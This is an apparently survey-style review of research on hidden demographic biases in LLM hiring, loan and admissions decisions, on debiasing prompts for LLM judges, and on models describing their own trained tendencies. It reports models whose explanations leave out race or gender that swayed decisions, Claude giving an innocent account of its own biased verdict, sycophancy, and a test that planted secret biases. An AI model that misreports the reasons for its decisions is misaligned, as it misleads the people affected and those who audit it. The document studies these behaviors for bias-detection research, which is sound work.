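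Claude cited religion in about 43 flipped pairs, too few to cover every decision that religion changed. Even if religion had changed the decision in all 43, Claude would have left it out in about 49 of the 92 cases.

The evidence is stronger for ethnicity, which Claude cited in only 1.7% of flipped pairs. It approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often over 1,490 applications, a net change of about 89 decisions. In one pair, a janitor reported an annual income of $156,564. Claude called this a "strong income level" and approved the loan when the application described him as African American, but found the income implausible for his job and raised the possibility of fraud when it described him as Caucasian.

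### Results across models and tasks

Arcuschin and colleagues had seven models judge 1,336 résumés for an IT job at Meta, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows how many models had each unverbalized bias and the size of the effects in percentage points.

| Favored version | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5 models (2.8–5.1) | 5 models (1.5–2.8) | 3 models (2.6–6.0) |
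| Racial or ethnic minority | 5 models (2.7–5.1) | 2 models (2.0–6.0) | 4 models (2.6–5.8) |
| Minority religion | none | 1 model (3.7) | none |
| Fluent in Spanish | 1 model (4.0) | none | none |
| Proficient in English | none | 3 models (2.1–4.8) | none |
| Formal tone | none | 2 models (3.3–4.4) | none |

The pipeline flagged 52 biases, but many come from variants of the same test. For example, four of the six flagged for Claude in hiring concern gender. A third of the 52 have confidence intervals that include zero, despite being statistically significant. Those intervals are probably too wide, because the method for calculating them treats the two paired versions as separate samples.

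Effects of a few points are common in these tasks. In a separate check on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, saying that a candidate would relocate raised the acceptance rate by 2.2 to 3.1 points. Signaling that the candidate was Black raised it by 2.0 to 2.3 points.

The last three factors in the table were new discoveries. In one application for a vacation loan, Gemma 3 27B treated the purpose as a "significant red flag" when the applicant wrote casually. When the applicant wrote formally, strong finances outweighed the same concern in the model's response.

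QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was more likely to accept candidates who were fluent in Spanish, although the job didn't require it. To find out whether any second language would help, Arcuschin and colleagues compared four languages on four other models, using 200 résumés. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0. Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This suggests that the models respond partly to the ethnicity that Spanish implies, but none of these results were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of the résumé edits also added more than a language, such as one that gave a schoolteacher experience in bilingual education.

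Models cite most of the factors that affect their decisions, including some with much larger effects than the hidden ones. Living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points in one test, and the model cited it every time. The same factor can be cited in one task and hidden in another. Proficiency in English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in a hiring test, and the model cited it in 79% of its explanations. In loan decisions, Gemma 3 12B cited it in only 1% of flipped pairs.

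Training a model to reason doesn't seem to make it more likely to mention such factors. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ was trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. On the loan task, the pipeline filtered out about 97% of each model's significant factors because the model cited them, and each model had three unverbalized biases. By contrast, Chua and Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged artificial hints, such as a professor's suggested answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. A hint that stands out in the prompt may be easier to report than a learned tendency.

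### Models that name demographics

Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, mentions applicants' demographics far more often than the other models. In admissions, 67.5% of Grok's explanations of unaltered applications mentioned whether the applicant appeared to belong to a racial minority, compared with 6.0% of GPT-4.1's and 1.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's. In one answer, Grok inferred from the name Shanice that an applicant was probably from an underrepresented minority, and wrote that this "adds diversity value."

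The pipeline flagged only three factors in Grok, out of 30 that it flagged in at least one other model. Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent model, but they think it still has the underlying biases. The pipeline can't confirm this, because it drops frequently cited factors before measuring their effects. It never tested whether the minority factor in the example changed Grok's decisions.

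A model can also name a factor without admitting that it influenced the decision. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's demographics and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting." The formal definition counts such a dismissal as citing the factor, so if the demographics did affect the decision, the pipeline would treat a false denial as disclosure. In the same task, Grok approved women 2.1 points more often than men without regularly citing gender.

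### Hiring prompts with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had already identified by hand the race and gender effects in hiring. Arcuschin and colleagues reused the résumés from that study, so their matching results are not fully independent confirmation.

Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés with names and pronouns changed to signal race and gender. Given a simple prompt that told them not to discriminate, the models invited Black and White candidates to interview at nearly equal rates. When the researchers added Meta's name, the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Every bias that appeared favored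 Black candidates over White ones or women over men.

The gap disappeared when the commercial models reasoned briefly before answering, but it returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one setting where Claude Sonnet 4 favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, its decision flipped on 63 résumés. Karvonen and Marks found that its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender for any of them. Random flips can't explain this omission, because a gap that large means demographics changed at least some of the decisions.

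In one pair, Claude evaluated the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both evaluations mentioned about 20 years of IT experience, a military background and an unpolished format. Claude concluded that Williams's skills would transfer to a private company and recommended interviewing her "despite some format issues." It rejected Baker, citing the format and his lack of experience at modern technology companies.

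To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal activity of four open models. They first compared a model's average activity on texts about Black and White people, which gave them a direction *u* associated with race. They did the same for gender. As the model read a résumé, they replaced its activity *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*

where *v*·*u* measures how far the activity lies along the direction and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose texts about Black people average 3 on this scale and texts about White people average 1. Activity at 2.8 would then move to the midpoint, 2, and the rest of the activity would stay the same.

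The edit usually reduced the gap to less than one point, which is evidence that the models' internal representations of race and gender helped cause the gap. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group. Without the edit, models favored candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region, and they consider the effect of the edit their best evidence that race was involved. But the edit also had side effects, such as raising Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate in the Meta setting from 53.5% to 67.0%, a larger increase than closing the gap would require.

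### Why the direction differs from word pairings

The word-pairing tests in the previous section mostly found stereotypes that disadvantage women and minorities. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, for example, tended to link men with careers. But in the decision tasks, Gemini favored women by 2.9 points in hiring and 4.3 in admissions, and GPT-4.1 favored women in all three tasks.

Post-training could explain the difference. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that developers trained models to avoid unfair outcomes for disadvantaged groups, and that the models overcorrected. They have no direct evidence, and comparing base models with their post-trained versions would be a better test. Gao and colleagues offer some indirect support. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations, with newer models favoring Black-coded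 names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. They consider this reversal consistent with different post-training in 2023 and 2024.

Such training might leave word associations largely unchanged, because a list of words to sort may not raise the question of discrimination as clearly as a hiring decision about a named person does. Sun and colleagues found that a post-trained model tended to read "black" and "white" as colors, which fits this explanation.

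Two other explanations are less convincing. The first is that the word tests force a choice between groups, while these tasks judge one applicant at a time. But the models that Yin and colleagues tested also slightly favored women when choosing between two CVs. The second is that Meta's statements about diversity encouraged the models to favor minorities. When Karvonen and Marks removed those statements, the bias stayed about the same size.

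The direction of gender bias may also depend on the job. Arcuschin and colleagues tested only one job, so they can't tell whether models would also favor women for jobs associated with women, such as nursing. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. It contrasts this with Sivakaminathan and Musi's finding that ChatGPT's screening reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements.

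Loans provide a clearer counterexample. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) used real mortgage applications and found that several generations of models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants, with larger disparities for riskier loans. Arcuschin and colleagues, who found the opposite, used synthetic applications for many kinds of loans, but it isn't clear whether that explains the difference.

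The edits could also affect the direction. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that some may have changed more than the intended factor, and that female names may be linked to certain occupations in the data. Some gender edits put "male" or "female" before a job title, which is unusual in a résumé. Some race edits added membership in a historically Black fraternity, which a model could treat as an accomplishment. But Arcuschin and colleagues doubt that such flaws fully explain the direction, because it was consistent across thousands of applications and several developers' models.

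### What the pipeline can miss

The pipeline can only find a bias that o3 proposes and that GPT-4.1 mini can isolate. One proposed hiring factor was age, which is also part of the case against Workday. The edits that made a candidate seem older or younger also changed the amount of work experience, so the pipeline dropped the factor without testing its effect.

To test how well the pipeline detects hidden biases, Arcuschin and colleagues planted some in Gemma 3 27B. For each of 20 loan factors, they told the model to favor one version or the other, either secretly or openly. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), identified the direction of each correctly, and filtered out all 40 open ones as intended. It missed the other six because GPT-5 mini misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as citing the factor.

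This test was easier than finding a natural bias. The secret instructions told the model always to approve one version and reject the other, which should produce a much larger effect than a few points. The 20 factors also came from the pipeline's own list, so the test couldn't reveal factors that o3 fails to propose. The pipeline can miss natural biases even when o3 does propose them. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, it found a gender bias every time but an ethnicity bias only twice.

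The results also depend on GPT-5 mini's judgment of whether an explanation cites a factor. It agreed with two human annotators' consensus on 84 of 100 explanations, but on only 14 of the 21 that the annotators found ambiguous. It more often marked an uncited factor as cited than the reverse, so the results probably undercount unreported biases.

Identifying the factors a model cites, even perfectly, doesn't show whether they influenced its decision. A model can cite a factor that made no difference, or justify a biased decision with a trait that is common in the favored group. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models' reasoning and final answers. The correlation between the two was mostly below 0.6, so biased reasoning was only a rough guide to biased answers.

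## Telling a model about its own biases

People who know about a model's bias often try to correct it by adding a sentence to the prompt. Suppose an LLM judge tends to prefer answers that cite studies, even invented ones. A developer could try four things:

- Warn the judge, before it decides, that it may favor answers with citations. Researchers call this bias-aware prompting.
- Order the judge to ignore the citations.
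- Let the judge decide, then ask it to review its verdict for bias.
- Show the judge evidence of its own behavior, such as a record of its earlier answers.

Ways of telling a model about its biases differ in what they require of it. A warning only requires the model to watch for a known problem. An order to ignore something requires it to work out what it would have answered without that information. A review requires it to judge what caused a verdict it has already given. A record of past answers gives it information about itself that it otherwise lacks.

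### Warnings about seven biases

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu et al., 2026) tested warnings and reviews on three judges: Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. It covered seven biases, with 500 examples each. In the authority test, each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. Another model added invented citations to the incorrect answer and made the correct one sound casual or unsure. For example, one incorrect answer cited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die if charged past 100%.

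Other tests made incorrect answers sound more certain or gave them professional formatting. The position score measured the judge's consistency when the order of the answers was swapped. The other scores measured the share of correct verdicts.

The standard prompt already told the judge to avoid bias, so the experiment compares a general instruction with a specific one. The warning about authority bias explained that fake citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that a casual answer may be right. Each cell in the table gives the percentage scores with the standard prompt, with a warning, and after a review.

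| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Position (consistency) | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
| Longer answers | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
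| Positive tone | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

The warning helped most against fake authority, where it raised the three judges' scores by 12 to 24 points. Its effect on the other six biases averaged only 1.3 points. Across all 21 combinations of judge and bias, it raised 13 scores, lowered seven and left one unchanged.

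The authority scores can't reveal overcorrection, because the invented citations were always in the incorrect answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%, but it would do badly on ordinary questions, where good answers often cite real studies. The tests of confident wording and formatting have the same limitation.

### Why position may be harder to discount

With the position warning, consistency rose by 3.9 points for gpt-oss and 2.7 points for Gemma, but fell by 1.8 points for Claude. Claude's drop amounts to nine of the 500 pairs and may not be meaningful. Under the same review procedure, Claude's consistency was 91.8% in the main experiment and 92.6% in a later one, so scores can shift by nearly a point without any change in method.

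A judge can identify a fake citation in an answer, set it aside and check the remaining claim. It can't do this with position, which isn't part of either answer. A single comparison doesn't show whether a judge that chose the first answer would also have chosen it in second place. The warning also doesn't specify how much to adjust.

The warning could also reinforce the bias in judges that favor the second answer, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when comparing summaries. It described position bias as a preference for the first answer and instructed judges to reconsider if they were leaning that way by default. Yin, Wu and colleagues don't report which position each judge favored, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

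In the published prompts, the standard version asks which answer is factually correct, while the position warning comes with an instruction to consider how closely each answer follows the request. Some of the change in consistency may come from that difference rather than from the warning itself.

The warnings hardly helped with length and formatting, even though both are visible, so visibility doesn't explain all the results. For formatting, all three judges already scored above 90%, which left little room for improvement. But in the length test, Gemma chose the correct answer only 76.4% of the time without the warning and 75.4% with it. That test used math problems, and a judge can't work out which solution is right just from knowing that a long one may be wrong.

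### Asking a model to review its verdict

In the reviews, the judge received the question, both answers and its earlier choice, and looked for signs of a named bias. It then made a final decision given this analysis. This improved 20 of the 21 scores. The exception was gpt-oss's consistency, which fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Gemma's score on the length test rose from 76.4% to 91.6%, possibly because the judge had to give its verdict without an explanation but could check the math while writing out its reasoning during the review.

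Yin, Wu and colleagues didn't test asking for a second look without mentioning bias, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from just reconsidering the question. They did ask Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one. On the length test, this raised its score only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when they named the bias. But on the position test, the general request worked as well as the specific one.

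Reviews worked less well than warnings against fake authority. With the standard prompt, Claude chose the incorrect answer in 106 of the 500 cases. The review corrected 28 of these, and the warning corrected 62. The warning must also have turned about three correct choices into incorrect ones, since Claude's number of correct choices rose by only 59.

One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. Claude chose the answer that cited the paper as documenting a link with vaccination. In its review, Claude correctly noted that the journal had retracted the paper and that Wakefield had committed fraud. But it kept the answer, concluding that it seemed to have chosen it for its relevance to the question, not for its authority.

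This resembles the misleading explanations discussed in earlier sections. The model had the relevant facts about the paper but gave an innocent explanation for its own choice. The prompt's instruction to find bias only if there was clear, specific evidence made that outcome more likely, because a single verdict rarely provides such evidence.

Claude also doesn't seem to use any special knowledge of itself in these reviews. In another test, the researchers told Claude that the verdict under review came from a different model, and Claude's scores changed by at most 0.8 points on any of the seven biases.

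A simpler review is to ask the model "Could you be wrong?" after it answers. *Could you be wrong* demonstrates this with the word-pairing test. ChatGPT assigned seven family words, such as "wedding", to Sara and seven career words, such as "salary", to John. After the follow-up question, it acknowledged that its answer followed traditional gender roles and offered to revise the list. The result was similar in more than ten runs.

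ChatGPT explained the "too much choice" effect, the idea that having more options makes people less likely to choose or less satisfied, without mentioning that a large meta-analysis found an average effect near zero. It raised the controversy only when asked the same question, whether it could be wrong.

These demonstrations don't measure how often the question helps. ChatGPT also had its completed list of words in its context, and the pattern is obvious to any reader. Recognizing the pattern doesn't show that the model could have predicted it, or that its next list would be less biased. The study also didn't test how often the question would lead the model to find fault with unbiased answers.

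Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, asked an older model, Llama 2 7B, whether answers were biased. It flagged most of the biased ones, but also more than 90% of the unbiased ones. Follow-up challenges such as "Are you sure?" can also lower models' performance, according to work by Laban and colleagues cited in *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025).

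### Ordering a model to ignore something

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling model judges not to let the order of the responses influence them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested a similar instruction on judges that choose a score from a list and are biased by the order of the scores. Telling them to ignore the order left the bias at 0.99 times its original size, while giving them worked reference points reduced it to 0.66 times.

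Instructions have also failed to remove bias in hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks used four, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed explanation of fair hiring. In realistic prompts that included these instructions, they still found racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points, averaged over all four. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two prompts for reducing bias, and neither consistently produced less bias than the original prompt. In the leisure experiment described earlier, the user told the model not to factor in any preferences, but GPT-5.5's picks still followed its own preferences.

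Such instructions can reduce the differences between groups and still move decisions further from those the model would make without knowing a person's gender, race or ethnicity. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, showed this with GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 65 scenarios that each called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither.

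The researchers measured how strongly a model favored "yes" over "no", using its logits, the raw scores from which it calculates the probabilities of possible next tokens:

response = logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln(P(yes)/P(no))

A response of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. Each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The table shows the average absolute difference between a model's response to a scenario that states race and gender and its response to the blinded version.

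| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

Every instruction increased the distance. A shift of 3.85 logits multiplies the odds by 47, enough to move an evenly balanced decision to a 98% chance of "yes". But the same shift could move another decision from 99.3% to 99.99%, with almost no practical effect. The averages therefore don't show how many decisions changed.

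The instructions did reduce some of the average differences between groups, although both models continued to favor Black people under all three instructions. An instruction can narrow the gap between groups while moving responses further from the blinded ones. Suppose a model's blinded response is 1, but its response is 2 for a woman and 0 for a man. The gap between them is 2, and each response is 1 away from the blinded one. If an instruction changes both responses to 5, the gap disappears, but each response is now 4 away from the blinded one, and the model is much more likely to say yes to both people.

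In the experiment, both models gave more favorable responses on average when told to ignore race and gender than they did to the blinded scenarios. Some of the shift may have come from the new wording of the question rather than the information about race and gender.

In some scenarios, the instructions reversed a bias. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favored men by 0.67 logits, but it favored women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender.

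Christian and Mazor then put a version without race or gender into the same conversation. They presented it as the model's own rewrite and told the model to imagine it had never seen the original. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but the responses were still far from the blinded ones, by an average of 7.25 logits for GPT-4.1 and 3.81 for Qwen.

### Removing the information

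A developer can withhold information from a model instead of asking it to imagine not knowing it. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. The copy receives only that prompt, not the original conversation. If the prompt leaves out race and gender, the copy has no stated race or gender to ignore.

The researchers gave the models correctly blinded prompts and the copy's answers, so each model was shown how it would have decided and didn't have to predict it. Both models mostly adopted those answers, and their final responses no longer significantly favored any group. The final responses were also closer to the blinded ones than the responses the models gave with no instruction.

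Models were less reliable at using the tool unaided. GPT-4.1 used it for only 24% of decisions when told to ignore race and gender, 35% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them, and none when told not to discriminate. It never stated the person's race or gender in its calls, but its pronouns revealed gender in 33% of calls in the first case and 18% in the second.

Even a carefully blinded prompt can leave clues. As described earlier, models favored candidates with links to historically Black colleges, so deleting names and pronouns wouldn't have hidden everything relevant. Blinding also can't remove position, because a judge must read the answers in some order. But a second copy of the model could judge the answers in reverse order, which would amount to an order-swap test.

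Betley and colleagues found that blinding also worked for the coding agents that graded randomly labeled answers. When grading answers to everyday requests, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) both favored those labeled with the names of more capable models and, to a lesser extent, models from their own company.

The researchers then added one of two fairness instructions. The milder one, to load only the columns appropriate for a fair, objective assessment, removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The stricter one, to load only the question and answer columns, removed the bias in both.

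Neither instruction asked the agent to read the labels and then disregard them. An agent that followed the stricter instruction never loaded the labels. The milder one let the agent decide which columns were appropriate, and Codex may have loaded the model names anyway. The researchers didn't analyze the agents' tool calls for signs of bias, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Showing a model its earlier answers

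Vo and colleagues tested whether a model would be less biased if it could see its earlier answers. They asked each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a single conversation. When GPT-4o chose a random digit in separate conversations, it answered 7 about 70% of the time. In a single conversation, it chose each digit about 10% of the time.

The difference gives a measure called the B-score. For an answer *a*,

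B-score(*a*) = P_single(*a*) − P_multi(*a*)

where P_single is the share of separate conversations in which the model gave the answer, and P_multi is its share of the answers in one long conversation. For GPT-4o and the number 7, the score is about 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A positive score means that the model gives the answer less often when it can see its history.

The researchers tested eight models on 36 questions, and the effect depended on the type of question. When questions asked for a random choice, GPT-4o gave its most common answer an average of 77% of the time without its history and 29% with it. The share fell less for questions about its preferences, from 89% to 68%. In an imaginary vote between Trump and Biden, it chose Biden every time, with or without its history.

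Vo and colleagues interpret a score near zero in such cases as a sign of genuine preference. But a strong habit that persists when the model is shown its history would also score near zero, so the B-score can't distinguish the two. GPT-4o's stated confidence was even less informative about bias, because for a given question it was nearly the same for every option, including those the model chose far too often.

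The model could have balanced the list by avoiding digits it had already used, so the even spread doesn't show that it learned to choose randomly. A fair random source often repeats itself. The method also can't help someone who asks for only one number, because the model has no earlier answers in the conversation to draw on. For questions with a correct answer, repeating the question might suggest to the model that its previous answer was wrong.

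A clearer test of how a model can use evidence about itself would put a tally of its answers from separate conversations into a new prompt. If the tally showed that GPT-4o had picked the number 7 in 70 out of 100 earlier conversations, it might pick something else. But if it then picked 3 every time, the tally would have changed its most common answer without making its choice random.

### Naming words and phrases to avoid

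Prompts can also target a model's writing habits. In one public example, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, but there appears to be no published count of mentions with and without the instruction. Boggia's similar instruction, described earlier, cut the "not X, but Y" pattern by more than two-thirds in Italian essays. The ban on favorite character names, also described earlier, reduced repetition but sometimes led to a new favorite.

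A specific word or pattern may be easier to avoid than position bias because it appears in the text the model is writing. The model can leave out "goblin" without information about how often it usually writes the word. It would need more information about its habits to avoid overused words that nobody has listed. That may be why a general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't reduce repetition.

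### What to measure when using such a prompt

Running the same inputs with and without a debiasing prompt tests its effect. It helps to measure the original bias first, because correcting a bias that isn't there can make results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) simulated applying a statistical correction to an unbiased judge, and the share of the best items the judge identified fell from 86% to 79%. The correction changed the judge's scores, not its prompt, but an unnecessary warning in the prompt could have a similar effect.

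A model can appear less biased by refusing to answer, so its accuracy needs a separate test. Yang and colleagues used the Bias Benchmark for QA, in which some questions can be answered from the text and others can't. Prompting GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason about bias step by step reduced its bias score on the unanswerable questions almost to zero. But on the answerable questions, its correct answers fell from 89.1% to 71.5%, and its "unknown" answers rose from 7.1% to 26.8%.

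A common bias score can hide this problem:

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers/all answers except "unknown") − 1

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 52 with the stereotype and 48 against it. Its score is 0.04. If a new prompt makes it answer "unknown" 90 times and split the other ten evenly, the score improves to 0, although the model has become nearly useless. Mistral 7B came close to this with one debiasing prompt. Its score on answerable questions improved slightly, but its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 17.1%. Mistral 7B is an older model, but Yang and colleagues found similar evasion in three newer ones, including Mistral Small 24B.

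In hiring, the equivalent check is to measure the overall acceptance rate. The prompts in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* made models less likely to hire candidates in general, and measuring only the difference between men and women would miss this.

Even removing a bias may not make a judge more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* averaged judges' scores over different orders of the scoring options, which canceled out the position bias. Compared with scoring repeatedly in one order, averaging clearly improved agreement with human ratings mainly for judges with a strong position bias.

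To detect overcorrection, the feature that attracts the judge must sometimes appear in the better answer. For the authority test, this would mean adding citations to the correct answer in half the cases. Let *r* be the judge's accuracy when the correct answer has the citation, and *w* its accuracy when the incorrect answer has it. Then

accuracy = (*r* + *w*)/2

bias = *r* − *w*

A positive bias means the judge favors citations, and a negative one means it penalizes them. The table uses invented numbers to show how a warning could look successful without helping.

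| | Citation in incorrect answer (*w*) | Citation in correct answer (*r*) | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 79% | 97% | 88% | +18 points |
| After the warning | 91% | 85% | 88% | −6 points |

The full results show that the judge is no more accurate and now has a smaller bias in the opposite direction. A test that looked only at *w* would show a 12-point improvement. A developer might accept the new bias in exchange for the old one, but would need both halves of the test to know about it.

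Christian and Mazor observed this kind of reversal when they asked models to take sides in 60 disputes. The prompts contained both people's accounts, and the researchers varied which person was the user. GPT-4.1 favored the user by an average of 9.34 logits. When the user told it not to be sycophantic or biased in their favor, it favored the other person by an average of 5.94. Even without that instruction, it sided against the user in a minority of disputes, so an average near zero could still include unfair decisions in both directions. Finding them requires comparing the two versions of each dispute.

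## Learned tendencies that models can describe

Models can sometimes describe their own tendencies correctly. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they then asked a model how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking." Nothing in its training data had described it that way.

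### Training a tendency without naming it

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments on open models. In the first, the training examples showed choices such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. In the second, the examples contained code with security flaws. In the third, the model played a game in which it had to get another player to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing its aim.

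As Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Interpretability*, the original study's training data contained no statements such as "GPT-4o is risk-seeking", and its prompts gave no clues to the trained tendency, so models could not copy the answer from either. The study also included models trained to avoid risk, so claiming to like risk was not always correct.

The table gives the share of answers in the replication that described the trained tendency, after fine-tuning either all of a model's layers or just one.

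| Tendency | Model | All layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 82% | 85% |
| Secret word "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% | 56% |

Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how untrained models answered, which makes these figures harder to interpret. In one question, they asked whether the model preferred risk or safety, so a random guess would be right half the time. In another, they told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way.

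A further experiment provides a rough baseline by using steering vectors, fixed sets of numbers added to a model's internal activity to imitate the effect of fine-tuning. Vectors for risk led the model to describe itself as risk-seeking in 100% of answers, while vectors for insecure code did so in only 10% to 11%. Vectors for insecure code led the model to describe its code as insecure in 76% to 87% of answers, compared with 18% to 22% for the risk vectors.

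*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes an earlier steering result of this kind as evidence that models use an introspective mechanism. But a vector that pushes a model toward risk might make it both choose the riskier lottery and write "risk" when asked about itself, even if the model never compares its answer with its choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training may teach the self-description along with the behavior. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* suggests that pretraining text may already connect the two, for example by linking insecure code with statements about writing it.

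### Reporting how much each factor counts

Plunkett and colleagues tested a less obvious kind of tendency. They invented 100 characters, each with one type of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose the option with the higher score:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅

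where *a* is an option's value on an attribute and *w* is the weight. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and the other attributes are equal. A condo rated 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area scores 52, and one rated 0.4 and 0.2 scores 24, so he picks the first.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without revealing the weights behind them. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and in separate conversations asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing as that character. Reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised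 the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

If weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, a model could reach a correlation of 0.54 by reporting only whether each attribute counted for or against an option and being right 81% of the time. These reports would still be informative, because a single choice between condos that differ in five ways doesn't show which attributes Macbeth likes.

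### Comparing a model with an outside observer

A model might describe its own behavior correctly using only information that any observer could have. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o to predict Llama's behavior. Llama was fine-tuned on the correct answers to questions such as what the second character of its response to a given prompt would be, and GPT-4o was fine-tuned on the same kind of facts about Llama. If Llama relied only on the training examples, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have predicted Llama's behavior at least as well as Llama did.

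On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples didn't close the gap. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude, but didn't train it to predict its new answers. Its predictions still matched its new behavior more often than its old behavior (35.4% against 21.7%).

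Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves: a model internally works out the start of its answer, then reads off its second character. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. When predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than a guess of the most common name. That result covers name prediction, at least in older models, but it doesn't show whether a model knows its favorite name, because a model that calls most of its heroes Elias can't do much better than guessing "Elias" every time.

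The self-prediction advantage also disappeared for sycophancy. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would give in when challenged, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy.

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama poorly because it had trouble imitating such a different model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect*, the study of language questions described earlier, avoids this problem by comparing nearly identical models, such as two copies of OLMo 2 trained from different random starting points. If a model relies only on knowledge that both copies share, its answers should fit the other copy's probabilities about as well as its own.

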